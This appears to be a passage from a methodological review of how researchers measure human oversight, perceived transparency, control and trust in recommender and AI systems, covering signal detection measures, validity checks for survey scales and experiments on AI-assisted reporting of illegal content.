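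### What people will give up for control

None of these measures shows how much people care about control. Someone can give 7 out of 7 to both "I want to decide" and "I want good results", because rating one highly doesn't require rating the other lower. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) made people weigh the two against each other.

In the first experiment, British adults imagined investing 10% of their monthly income through either a human expert or an algorithm. Each option either gave them the final say or made the investment automatically, and each promised a return of either 3% or 21%. Participants saw one of the 16 possible combinations at random, with both options side by side, and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The second experiment gave people £1 to invest. In the third, which was about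 dating, the expert or the algorithm picked a match with 75% or 95% accuracy. The three samples add up to 631 people, although the abstract gives a total of 841.

The table shows how much of the variation in preference each feature explained. The first figure is for what the algorithm offered and the second for what the expert offered.

| Experiment | People | Better outcome | Final say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
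| Investing, imagined | 211 | 25.5% / 20.1% | 1.4% / 2.0% |
| Investing, with £1 | 210 | 24.8% / 21.4% | 0.5% / under 0.1% |
| Dating, imagined | 210 | 10.1% / 7.5% | 14.8% / 13.3% |

With investments, people cared much more about returns than about having the final say. In dating, they cared somewhat more about the final say than about accuracy. Whether the adviser was human made little difference, though people slightly preferred the human expert in dating.

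The averages also give a rough estimate of how much people valued control, which a rating scale for perceived control can't provide. In the first experiment, raising the algorithm's return by 18 percentage points increased preference for it by 2.40 points, and giving people the final say increased it by 0.50. If preference rises linearly with return, the final say was worth 18 × 0.50/2.40, or nearly 4 percentage points of return. For dating, the same calculation gives about 26 percentage points of accuracy. That exceeds the 20-point difference tested, so it is safer to conclude only that the final say mattered more than that difference.

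The figures depend on the options the researchers chose. Returns of 3% and 21% are far apart, and control would probably have explained more of the variation if they had been closer. Schaap and colleagues' conclusion that agency is unimportant when real money is at stake comes from an experiment in which the two promised returns on £1 differed by only 18 pence. They also planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed one as small as the effect of control in the first experiment. Because each person rated only one pair of options, the data describe group averages and can't show how any individual trades off control against outcomes.

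Investing and dating also differ from a feed, which involves thousands of small choices that few people would want to approve one by one. A similar experiment on feeds could let people choose between a feed with no settings, where nine out of ten clips are good, and a feed with working settings, where seven out of ten are good. If most people chose the feed without settings, low use of settings in a platform's logs might reflect preference rather than a failure to understand the system.

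## Oversight and how to measure it

Oversight requires someone to notice that the system is behaving wrongly and then stop, correct or report it. Viewers who prefer a feed without settings can ignore the settings and lose nothing they want, but oversight can't be left to preference, because a fault in the ranking does damage whether or not anyone enjoys looking for it. Oversight should therefore be measured by how well people detect and respond to faults, since they can feel watchful while missing every one. Surveys of people's willingness to report content have a similar limit because they record only intentions.

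Researchers measure oversight performance by giving people cases where it is already known whether something is wrong, and recording what they do. Some cases must contain no fault, because otherwise a person who reports everything would get a perfect score.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that a person is effective at it if and only if she meets four conditions:

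1. Causal power: she can change the system or its effects.
2. Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
3. Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which a bored or exhausted person may be unable to do.
4. Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university admissions system may meet the other three conditions and use his position to make the outcomes worse.

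Sterz and colleagues list factors that help or hinder overseers. They link a system's understandability only to epistemic access, but they link training to all four conditions for effective oversight. A clear explanation doesn't help someone who has only "pseudo-options", their term for controls that seem to work but make no relevant difference, such as a broken stop button. The disconnected "more news" slider in the invented video app is also a pseudo-option.

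The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, and the paper doesn't test them on overseers. They also rely on vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues chose deliberately because different systems call for different amounts of knowledge and control. But this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether an overseer knows enough without checking whether she catches faults. The conditions are more useful for working out why oversight failed than for measuring how well it went.

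Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. For intervention to succeed, the overseer must be able to act, which includes having the authority and skill, and an action that addresses the risk must be feasible at that moment.

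The definition covers only deliberate oversight by people whom an organisation has assigned and trained, so it excludes ordinary viewers, even those who notice and report a fault. The same steps can still show where these viewers are likely to fail. The table uses two examples, a viewer whose setting for fewer sports clips has stopped working and another user who has come across a threatening post.

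| What she needs | Viewer with the broken setting | User reporting the post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available information | She sees the clips, but not what she would have seen without the setting | The post is in front of her, though some context may be missing |
| Detection | She would have to keep a rough count over hundreds of clips | She only has to read the post |
| Interpretation | She must rule out chance, or a big tournament that week | She must decide whether the post is illegal and under which law |
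| Capability to act | She can't repair the ranking | She can file a report, but the platform decides what happens |
| A feasible action | She can complain, if the app has a place for it | She can fill in a form, if she has the patience |
| Fitting intentions | She opened the app to relax | She may want to protect others, or to silence an opponent |

A label explaining why one clip was recommended would do little for this viewer. A notice comparing her feed with and without the setting would help her more. If the app instead halves the reach of one region's clips, viewers elsewhere fail at the first step. The user reporting the post has the information she needs but may struggle to interpret it, so she could benefit from help with the law.

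Gaube and colleagues also describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm. People can take over when a system fails, detect its errors, or intervene on the errors while leaving sound outputs alone. In the third case, an unnecessary intervention is also a failure.

### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Signal detection theory is a method for measuring both kinds of failure. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) do the same in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, where they apply the theory to inaccurate and unfair outputs.

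Suppose the invented app employs reviewers to check its rankings. In a test, one group of reviewers sees only the rankings, and another also sees explanations. Each group judges 200 rankings, and the researchers have planted faults in 100 of them. Reporting a faulty ranking counts as a hit, and reporting a sound one counts as a false alarm.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
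| Hits | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| False alarms | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | −0.14 |

The theory assumes that every ranking strikes a reviewer as more or less suspicious. Faulty rankings look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reviewer reports whatever exceeds her threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

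d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Half the curve lies below its average, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84. So d′ is about 1.09 without explanations (0.25 + 0.84) and about 1.06 with them (0.67 + 0.39).

The criterion shows where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

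A positive value means the reviewer needs strong evidence before she reports a problem, and a negative value means she reports readily. In this example, the explanations moved the threshold and left sensitivity almost unchanged. A researcher who counted only hits would find an improvement of 15 percentage points, but the app could have achieved the same increase by telling reviewers to report more. If hits had risen to 75% while false alarms stayed at 20%, d′ would have risen to 1.52, and the reviewers would have become better at telling faulty rankings from sound ones.

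A lower threshold can still be the right choice. Suppose that outside the test only 100 of every 10,000 rankings are faulty. With explanations, reviewers would catch 15 more faults and raise 1,485 more false alarms, or 99 false alarms for each additional fault caught. That many false alarms may be acceptable to catch a fault that hides a whole region, but hardly to catch a slightly outdated clip.

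The test is also small. If the judgements are independent, the difference between the two d′ values has a margin of error of about ±0.5. The explanations could therefore have raised sensitivity considerably without the test detecting it, and the researchers would need many more judgements to conclude that nothing had changed.

The formula fails when someone catches every fault, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tests whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases. Ten hits out of ten then count as 10.5/11, or about 95%. Researchers who don't want to assume bell curves can use another sensitivity index, A′, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. *Towards a Signal Detection Based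 Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes it for explanations in recommender systems. A′ is about 0.79 in both groups of the invented test, so it leads to the same conclusion.

Studies also differ in what they count as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts hits and false alarms only in cases where the person first disagreed with the AI system. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and accepting incorrect advice is a false alarm. A high hit rate therefore shows that people accepted the system's advice when they should have, whereas in the reviewer test it shows that they intervened when needed.

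*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that AI recommendations affect how much evidence people consider sufficient, and therefore which errors they make. Two designs could then produce equally accurate decisions even though people miss more faults with one and raise more false alarms with the other.

### An experiment on reporting illegal content

Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to let users report content they believe is illegal, and a report must explain why. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistance helps people do this. The researchers recruited participants in Germany through Prolific and analysed data from 450 of them, 150 in each of three randomly assigned groups.

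Participants used a reporting form modelled on Facebook's. Each saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law, such as posts that incited hatred or offered prescription drugs for sale. For each illegal post, participants had to choose the legal provision it broke, give reasons and recommend an action. One group had no AI assistance. The second had an AI assistant that highlighted one provision and gave a short rationale for it. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected.

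In both groups that had an assistant, the assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. The researchers used three types of error. For a post inciting hatred, the assistant could name a closely related provision such as incitement to crime (a near miss), a related but wider one such as religious defamation (overbroad), or an irrelevant one such as forgery of data (out of scope). The group that saw arguments on both sides got the same wrong provision as the other assisted group, with stronger arguments for it than for the other provisions.

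| Participants who chose the correct provision | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

A rationale didn't protect people from wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, 54% of people shown a rationale chose a wrong provision, compared with 26% of those shown arguments on both sides. This difference is far too large to attribute to chance. Near misses misled people the most, and the arguments helped more with them than with out-of-scope errors. This makes sense because people can reject an irrelevant law without help, but a plausible mistake is hard to spot.

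Across all three types of error, the percentages in the table imply that the odds of choosing correctly were about 3.3 times as high. Sekwenz and colleagues describe the benefit as a roughly tenfold increase in those odds, but that figure applies to near misses.

When the assistant was right, people gave slightly more correct answers with the single suggestion than with the arguments, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The results don't establish that the two designs were equally accurate either. People took longer with the arguments (a median of 236 seconds against 204), but the statistical evidence for this delay was borderline.

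The better design depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment it was wrong half the time, which favours the arguments. If the percentages in the table held elsewhere, the single suggestion would produce more correct reports once the assistant was right more than about 86% of the time. That threshold is rough because it depends on the uncertain gap between 86.7% and 82.0%. Users might also check a mostly reliable assistant less carefully, which would make its remaining errors more harmful.

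The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explaining. The two assistants differed both in the arguments they gave and in whether they highlighted a provision, so the improvement may have come from removing the highlight. Nobody received a suggestion without a rationale, and the paper gives no accuracy figure for people who had no assistant. The experiment therefore can't show whether a wrong suggestion with a rationale is worse than the same suggestion alone or no suggestion at all.

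We can't calculate d′ for reporting illegal posts from this paper either, because it reports no false-alarm rate, and the researchers excluded some people for reporting harmless posts. A design that made users report everything could have scored well on accuracy, which the paper measures only on illegal posts.

Two coders rated the reasons people wrote and found no reliable differences between the groups. The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that a single explained suggestion "can degrade" these reasons compared with unaided reporting, since people without an assistant received slightly lower average ratings on all four measures. Better choices of provision also didn't lead to milder sanctions, so a user can identify the correct law and still recommend a disproportionate response. When the assistant made an overbroad error, 92% of people who saw arguments on both sides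 recommended a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 81% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be chance.

### How much an explanation could help

When explanations make no difference in an experiment, there are at least two possible reasons: the explanations were poor, or the task left little for any explanation to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to distinguish these, part of which can be done before anyone sees an explanation.

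The researcher first defines the decision: what might be true, how likely it is, what the person can do and how many points each outcome earns. In the reviewer test, a ranking is either faulty or sound, half are faulty, and a correct decision to report it or leave it earns one point. The researcher then compares several average scores:

| Decision-maker | Invented average score |
| --- | --- |
| Ideal reasoner who knows only that half the rankings are faulty | 0.50 |
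| Ideal reasoner who sees only the reviewers' unaided decisions | 0.70 |
| Ideal reasoner who uses all the information about each ranking | 0.90 |
| Reviewers without explanations | 0.70 |
| Reviewers with explanations | 0.70 |

Guo and colleagues define three values from such scores. The theoretic value is the most anyone could gain from the information about each case, here 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's own decisions don't already capture, here 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The behavioural value is what people actually gain when they receive the explanation, here zero. The explanations therefore didn't help, even though the task left room for improvement. If the ideal score had been 0.72, even excellent explanations could hardly have helped, and the researchers should have chosen another task.

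If only one ranking in 100 is faulty, a reviewer who never reports a fault is right 99% of the time, and no explanation could improve on that by more than one percentage point. A study of oversight should therefore penalize reviewers more for missing a serious fault than for raising a false alarm.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such an explanation can help people only by making it easier to use information they already have. The proof doesn't cover most feed users, because they can't see all the inputs. The viewer in the invented app, for example, doesn't know her predicted chance of finishing a clip, and she could learn it from an explanation.

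For the regional fault, the theoretic value of what a viewer outside the affected region sees is close to zero, because even an ideal reasoner could do little better than guess from her screen. Helping her read it more carefully would therefore make almost no difference.

To calculate the ideal score, researchers need cases with known answers. If the cases contain text or images, a statistical model can memorise them and seem perfect. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data they held back. For a commercial feed, the platform owns much of the necessary data.

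They tried the method on data from two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the information in the highlights. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Almost none of the explanations added much to what people's own decisions already captured, and none clearly improved accuracy.

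Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the second result before the study took place, but they made that calculation after the result was known. Predicting the results of new studies would be a harder test.

### The Supervisor's doubts about explainability

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls it a flawed assumption that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight. In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the EDPS accepts that explanations can help people understand how a system generally works, but warns that they may not reveal when the system faces an unusual case that it handles badly, which is when oversight matters most. A coherent explanation may even make a flawed system look trustworthy.

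As evidence, EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation. Something similar happened to the people who received a wrong legal suggestion with a rationale. But as EDPS describes the experiment, either the wrong recommendation or the explanation could have caused the drop in accuracy, which weakens the experiment as evidence about explanations.

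Another of its examples is a failure that no explanation could have fixed. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The advisers also found the outputs hard to assess, so better explanations might have helped them recognise mistakes. But where managers prohibited overrides, the advisers would still have lacked the causal power to correct those mistakes.

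EDPS nonetheless recommends that systems explain their decisions. This is consistent with its criticism if explanations are one aid among several and their effect depends on what they reveal. An explanation of why the invented app ranked a clip first does not show which kinds of clip the app tends to rank badly. A warning about those kinds would be more useful to a reviewer, and researchers could test such a warning by including those clips among the planted faults.

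## Perceived performance and the problem of overlapping scales

Perceived performance is a viewer's own judgement of how well an app does its job, usually made without any warning about the clips it ranks badly. Researchers usually measure it by asking viewers how good the recommendations are. It complicates studies of transparency because people who think an app is good may also call it clear and say they feel in control of it, even if nobody has explained anything to them or given them a setting that works.

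Measured accuracy differs from perceived performance. Suppose a video app predicts that a viewer will finish ten clips and she finishes seven, making it 70% accurate. She may still rate it highly because her last app got only four right, or badly because the three wrong predictions came first. Completion may also be the wrong measure for her, since she finishes cooking clips while washing up without caring about them.

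The names of scales can hide this difference. In the survey of 171 people by Hellmann and colleagues, "recommendation accuracy" is participants' rating of how well the items matched their preferences, not a measured hit rate. *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) uses the clearer name "perceived system effectiveness" for questions about whether a system is useful and helps people make better choices.

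Perceptions and measurements can also disagree. In *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024), participants thought explanations were most effective when they compared a recommendation with things they had consumed before, but this didn't match the effects the study measured. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people rated an AI system's accuracy slightly higher when it gave textual explanations, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = .272).

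### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency for a general impression to influence ratings of particular qualities. Suppose how much people like an app accounts for half the variation in their clarity ratings and half the variation in their control ratings, and nothing else connects the two. The ratings will correlate at 0.50. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that people who understand the app feel more in control.

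The results from Hellmann and colleagues are compatible with a halo, but they don't establish one. Perceived accuracy correlated at 0.54 with the transparency factor about output, which covers why the system recommended the items, and at between 0.17 and 0.31 with the other three transparency factors. One output item is "I can tell how well the recommendations match my preferences", which is close to a rating of the match itself. Good recommendations may also be easier to understand, since a keen cook can see at once why she got a cooking clip. Hellmann and colleagues favour this last explanation.

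If a general impression of the service dominated every answer, overall satisfaction should correlate strongly with people's other answers. In this survey it correlated at only 0.15 to 0.31 with the transparency factors and 0.34 with perceived control. But participants rated services where they already had an account, so the sample probably included few people who had hated a service and left. When people vary less in how much they like a service, a general impression produces smaller correlations.

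### Questions that overlap

Scales can also correlate because their items mean nearly the same thing. One of the two items in the interaction factor of the transparency questionnaire is "I know what needs to be changed in order to get better recommendations". A typical item for perceived control would be "I can change my feed when I want to". Someone who agrees with the second item almost has to agree that she knows what to change. She could also know what to change but be unable to change it, because the app may have no setting for it. Still, the wording alone will produce some correlation between "transparency" and "control".

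In the survey, the interaction factor was worded most like perceived control, but the two correlated at only 0.35. The functionality factor, whose items mostly ask whether the system provided information, correlated with perceived control at 0.50, although a gap of this size is only borderline evidence of a real difference. Similar wording is a good reason to check whether two scales overlap, but it doesn't prove that they measure the same thing.

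Some studies combine different qualities in one score. The "explanation quality" measure in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* covers both whether an explanation makes the process clear and whether people are confident they would like the recommended item. A higher score could mean that the explanation was clearer or that the item looked better. *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), a study of explanations for film recommendations, measures trust with the statement "I doubt that the system will recommend movies that I will like". This measures how well people expect the system to perform, so it would plausibly correlate with satisfaction.

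### Testing whether two scales differ

Discriminant validity is evidence that two scales measure different things. A correlation below 1 between them is not enough, because noise alone would lower it. Researchers can correct for noise if they know each scale's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise. They often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha.

Suppose a clarity scale has a reliability of 0.80, a control scale has one of 0.75, and their scores correlate at 0.70:

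corrected correlation = 0.70 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.70 / 0.775 ≈ 0.90

A correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation in each score unshared, but most of that is measurement error. After correction for this error, the scales share about 82% of their variation and barely differ. With 171 respondents, sampling error alone would give the corrected correlation a range of roughly 0.79 to 0.99. The scores would also be nearly useless for finding people who think the app is clear but don't feel in control, because if the two scores vary equally, only about a quarter of the variation in the difference between them is real.

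The correction adjusts only for noise. In alpha, everything the items share counts as signal, including any halo effect, so a corrected correlation of 0.90 may mean that clarity and control are nearly the same thing, or that both scales mostly measure how much people like the app.

The Fornell–Larcker test compares the variance two scales share with the variance each scale shares with its own items. Two scales pass if each one's average variance extracted (AVE), the average of its squared loadings, is larger than their squared correlation. The interaction items have loadings of 0.896 and 0.892, so the interaction factor's AVE is (0.803 + 0.796) / 2, or about 0.80. The AVE for perceived control is 0.78, and the squared correlation between the two scales is 0.12, so they pass easily.

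One pair of scales in Hellmann and colleagues' survey fails the test, although they report that every pair passed. The two scales measure trust in the service's benevolence and in its integrity. Their squared correlation in the paper's table is 0.66, well above the AVE of 0.48 for integrity. The failure doesn't involve the transparency factors, but it is a reason to check the table as well as the text describing it.

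The result can also depend on whether researchers correct the correlation for measurement error. If the invented clarity and control scales have three equally good items each, their AVEs are about 0.57 and 0.50. The scales just pass with the uncorrected squared correlation of 0.49, which is below both AVEs, but fail badly with the corrected value of 0.82. The corrected value is the right one to use because an AVE describes what items share after setting their noise aside.

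The heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT) avoids this ambiguity by working from the individual items. It divides the average correlation between items on different scales by the typical correlation between items on the same scale. In the example, clarity items correlate with each other at 0.57 on average, control items at 0.50, and clarity items with control items at 0.48:

HTMT = 0.48 / √(0.57 × 0.50) ≈ 0.90

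Researchers usually worry when the HTMT ratio exceeds 0.85 or 0.90. Here it equals the corrected correlation, because both calculations use the same information. HTMT is less accurate when some items on a scale measure the concept much better than others. Neither HTMT nor the Fornell–Larcker test can explain why two scales overlap so much, and passing doesn't show that either scale measures what its name says.

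### Comparing groups and relying on one questionnaire

Measurement invariance means that a scale works the same way for different groups, such as viewers with and without a notice. Researchers first check whether the same items belong together in both groups, then whether the loadings are equal, and finally whether people with the same level of the construct give the same average answers to each item. They can compare group averages only if the scale passes the last check.

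Suppose a notice visibly contains information, so people rate each of the four functionality items about what the system provided one point higher. Their answers to the fifth item, about understanding how the system judges quality, stay the same. The average score rises by 0.8 though nobody understands more. An invariance test with enough people could detect this because the notice affected only some items. It would miss a notice that made people more generous on every item, because the scores would look the same as those from a real increase in transparency.

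Common method variance is variation that answers share because researchers collected them in the same way. If people rate everything in one sitting on the same agree–disagree scale, those who tend to agree will score high on clarity, control and performance. Researchers often test whether one factor accounts for most of the variation in the answers, but this catches only extreme cases. A better check is to include a marker, a scale that should be unrelated to the others, and test whether it correlates with them anyway.

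The survey by Hellmann and colleagues allows a rough check of this kind, because people also described how they make decisions. Calling oneself rational and calling oneself intuitive correlated at −0.20, whereas the two would tend to go together if most people agreed with whatever they read. This is mild evidence against a general habit of agreeing, but it doesn't rule out a halo around Netflix, which wouldn't show up in how people describe themselves. Researchers can avoid more of the problem by using different methods, such as a test of understanding alongside a rating of control.

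### A borrowed trust questionnaire

Researchers who want to avoid writing poor questions often borrow an established scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI. It has seven positive items, such as "I am confident in the system", and five negative ones. Jian, Bisantz and Drury created it in 2000 for automation in general. They found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust and treated the two as opposite ends of one scale. Later researchers often replaced "the system" with "the AI" and rarely checked whether the scale still worked.

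The study analysed answers from 1,485 people in the US. Each watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems, chosen at random, behaved well and the other badly. The bad chatbot gave 50 as bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A model with one trust factor fitted the answers poorly (RMSEA 0.157, CFI 0.887). A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better (RMSEA 0.103, CFI 0.952), though its RMSEA still missed the study's benchmark of 0.06. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting one score for trust and one for distrust, and never combining them.

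Alpha would not have revealed the problem. It is 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items. Together with the correlation between the two scores, these figures give an alpha of about 0.94 for all 12 items, even though the single-factor model fails. A high alpha therefore doesn't show that items measure one thing, but *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) uses it to decide whether "I find this post clear and understandable" belongs to the same construct as transparency.

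Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, which is as strong as the correlation between the invented clarity and control scales. But because the trust and distrust scales are more reliable, correcting for noise changes the figure much less:

| | Clarity and control (invented) | Trust and distrust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between scores | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| Reliabilities | 0.80 and 0.75 | 0.94 and 0.88 |
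| Corrected correlation | 0.90 | −0.77 |
| Squared corrected correlation | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| AVEs | 0.57 and 0.50 | 0.73 and 0.60 |

By this calculation, trust and distrust barely pass the Fornell–Larcker test. Much of their correlation comes from the contrast between good and bad systems. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. The link between clarity and control can likewise be much stronger in a survey that mixes excellent and terrible services than in a survey of one service.

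The two factors may partly reflect how people respond to wording rather than a real difference between trust and distrust, because all the distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that theory supports the distinction. An earlier version of the study, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), also tested a newer eight-item scale, which performed well. That scale has only one negative item, so its good results don't show whether wording or a real difference produced the two factors in the older questionnaire.

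Perceived control scales with both positive and negative items have the same problem. Researchers who use one to study feeds should retest its factors with their own participants rather than assume that a validation for shopping sites or cars still holds.

### Varying performance and transparency separately

Researchers can find out whether better performance makes a system seem clearer by independently varying how well the system works and how much it discloses. Tests of a questionnaire cannot show whether this effect exists.

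*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), an early study, came close to this design. It involved 103 people on an online course who had submitted an essay for other students to grade. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh or careless graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to see only their final grade, the grade with an explanation of the adjustment, or both of these plus the individual grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Learners then answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

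| What learners saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When learners saw only a grade, the disappointed ones trusted the system much less than the others. The gap disappeared when they also saw an explanation, but returned when they saw the individual grades as well. Kizilcec concluded that people need some transparency but not too much. However, the gap disappeared with the explanation both because trust was higher among disappointed learners and because it was lower among those who got the grade they expected. The groups were also small. Based on the published statistics, only about 20 disappointed learners saw just a grade, and about 15 saw the grade, the explanation and the individual grades.

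Kizilcec randomised what learners saw but not whether their grade disappointed them. Learners who overrated their essays may have differed in other ways, such as confidence, so the study can't show that a disappointing grade itself lowered trust. The trust score also overlaps with what an explanation is supposed to change, because it combines perceived transparency, perceived performance and trust. It averages answers to four questions about whether people understood how the system computed their grade, whether the grading was fair, whether it was accurate and whether they trusted their peers. Understanding alone is unlikely to account for the rise from 3.02 to 3.72, because answers to that one question would have had to rise by 2.8 points on a five-point scale. But the average can't show how much each of the other three questions contributed.

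Zanwar (2023), in *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process*, randomised both reliability and transparency. In this student project, 61 people, most of them medical students or professionals, judged whether 15 skin lesions were melanomas with help from an algorithm. The algorithm was right every time for half of them and noticeably wrong three times for the rest. Only half learned how the developers had trained and tested it, including its error rate.

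The information made people feel they understood the algorithm better (p = .045), and the algorithm's reliability made no difference to this. This doesn't rule out a halo, because people gave these ratings before working through the 15 cases and hadn't yet seen the errors. People's overall evaluation of the algorithm was also about the same whether or not it made errors, at 4.59 and 4.74 out of 7. With about 30 people at each level, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 0.7 standard deviations or more. The transparency condition also included the error rate, which is information about performance.

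Other experiments have varied both accuracy and explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared three levels of accuracy and three of explanation fidelity, and accuracy had the largest effect on trust. For a system of medium accuracy, explanations that misrepresented its reasons lowered trust, while faithful ones did not. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, had people estimate jail terms in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. People trusted and relied on the AI more when it was more accurate. Everyone received an explanation, either human-like or abstract, so the experiment compares styles of explanation but doesn't test the effect of having one.

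None of these systems ranked a feed. In a similar experiment on the invented app, chance could decide whether nine or six of every ten clips match a viewer's interests, and whether she sees an accurate notice about the ranking. The averages, on scales from 1 to 7, might look like this:

| Feed | Notice | Clarity | Control | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six of ten clips match | No | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
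| Six of ten clips match | Yes | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Nine of ten clips match | No | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Nine of ten clips match | Yes | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

The notice raises clarity by 0.8 and control by 0.3 with either feed. The better feed raises clarity by 0.6 and control by 0.5, even though it adds no information or settings. To find out whether the better feed only seems clearer, the researchers could also ask viewers to predict how the app would rank new clips. If viewers with the better feed predict no more accurately than those with the worse feed, a halo effect is the likelier explanation. If they predict more accurately, the good clips may have helped them work out the ranking.

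The notice's effect on control could still come from overlapping questions, since viewers who have read the notice know better what to change. The researchers can reduce this risk by measuring control with statements that a viewer could disagree with even if she knew exactly how the ranking worked, such as "When I change a setting, my feed changes the way I wanted".

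## What a single survey can show about cause

A survey that questions each person once and involves no experiment shows only which answers are correlated, even if its ratings of clarity, control and performance measure what they are meant to. Researchers still use such surveys to argue that one thing causes another, often with a statistical model that connects the ratings with arrows. The researchers choose the direction of the arrows, and the model may fit the data just as well with some of them reversed.

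### A thesis on media platforms

In a master's thesis on the EU's ethics guidelines, written at the Open Universiteit in the Netherlands, Hooimeijer asked whether transparency is related to human agency and oversight. Hooimeijer combined and adjusted ideas from earlier studies into a model, then tested it by surveying 149 people about online media platforms.

The abstract reports that transparency, which here includes explainability, is related to agency and oversight. Higher perceived performance is said to "lead to" higher levels of both.

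The finding about transparency is only an association, and a study of 149 people has a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.23 or more. But "lead to" is a causal claim, and the abstract's phrase "scientific and empirical proof" overstates the evidence for it. People may feel in charge of a platform because it works well, rate it highly because they feel in charge, or give high ratings on both counts because they like it.

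If better performance does make people feel more in charge, a platform could create that feeling by improving its recommendations without disclosing anything. The finding about performance would then be a reason to build better recommenders, but not a reason for a transparency rule like Article 27.

### How a structural equation model works

Researchers often analyse surveys of this kind with a structural equation model. The model estimates latent constructs from questionnaire items, as confirmatory factor analysis does, and also estimates the paths between those constructs. Li and Singh (2023) describe the usual steps in *Statistically equivalent models with different causal structures*.

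Suppose the makers of the invented video app ask viewers three questions about each of clarity, control and performance. The researcher first specifies the model by drawing arrows from each construct to its three questions, and then between constructs, such as from clarity to control. The researcher also makes a claim by leaving out an arrow, namely that one construct has no direct effect on another.

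Next, the researcher checks that the data contain enough information to estimate the model. Nine items have 45 variances and covariances. A model that connects all three constructs has 21 quantities to estimate: six loadings, nine noise variances, three construct variances and three paths between the constructs. That leaves 24 degrees of freedom. If the model had more than 45 quantities, many different sets of values would fit equally well, and the researcher would have no basis for choosing between them.

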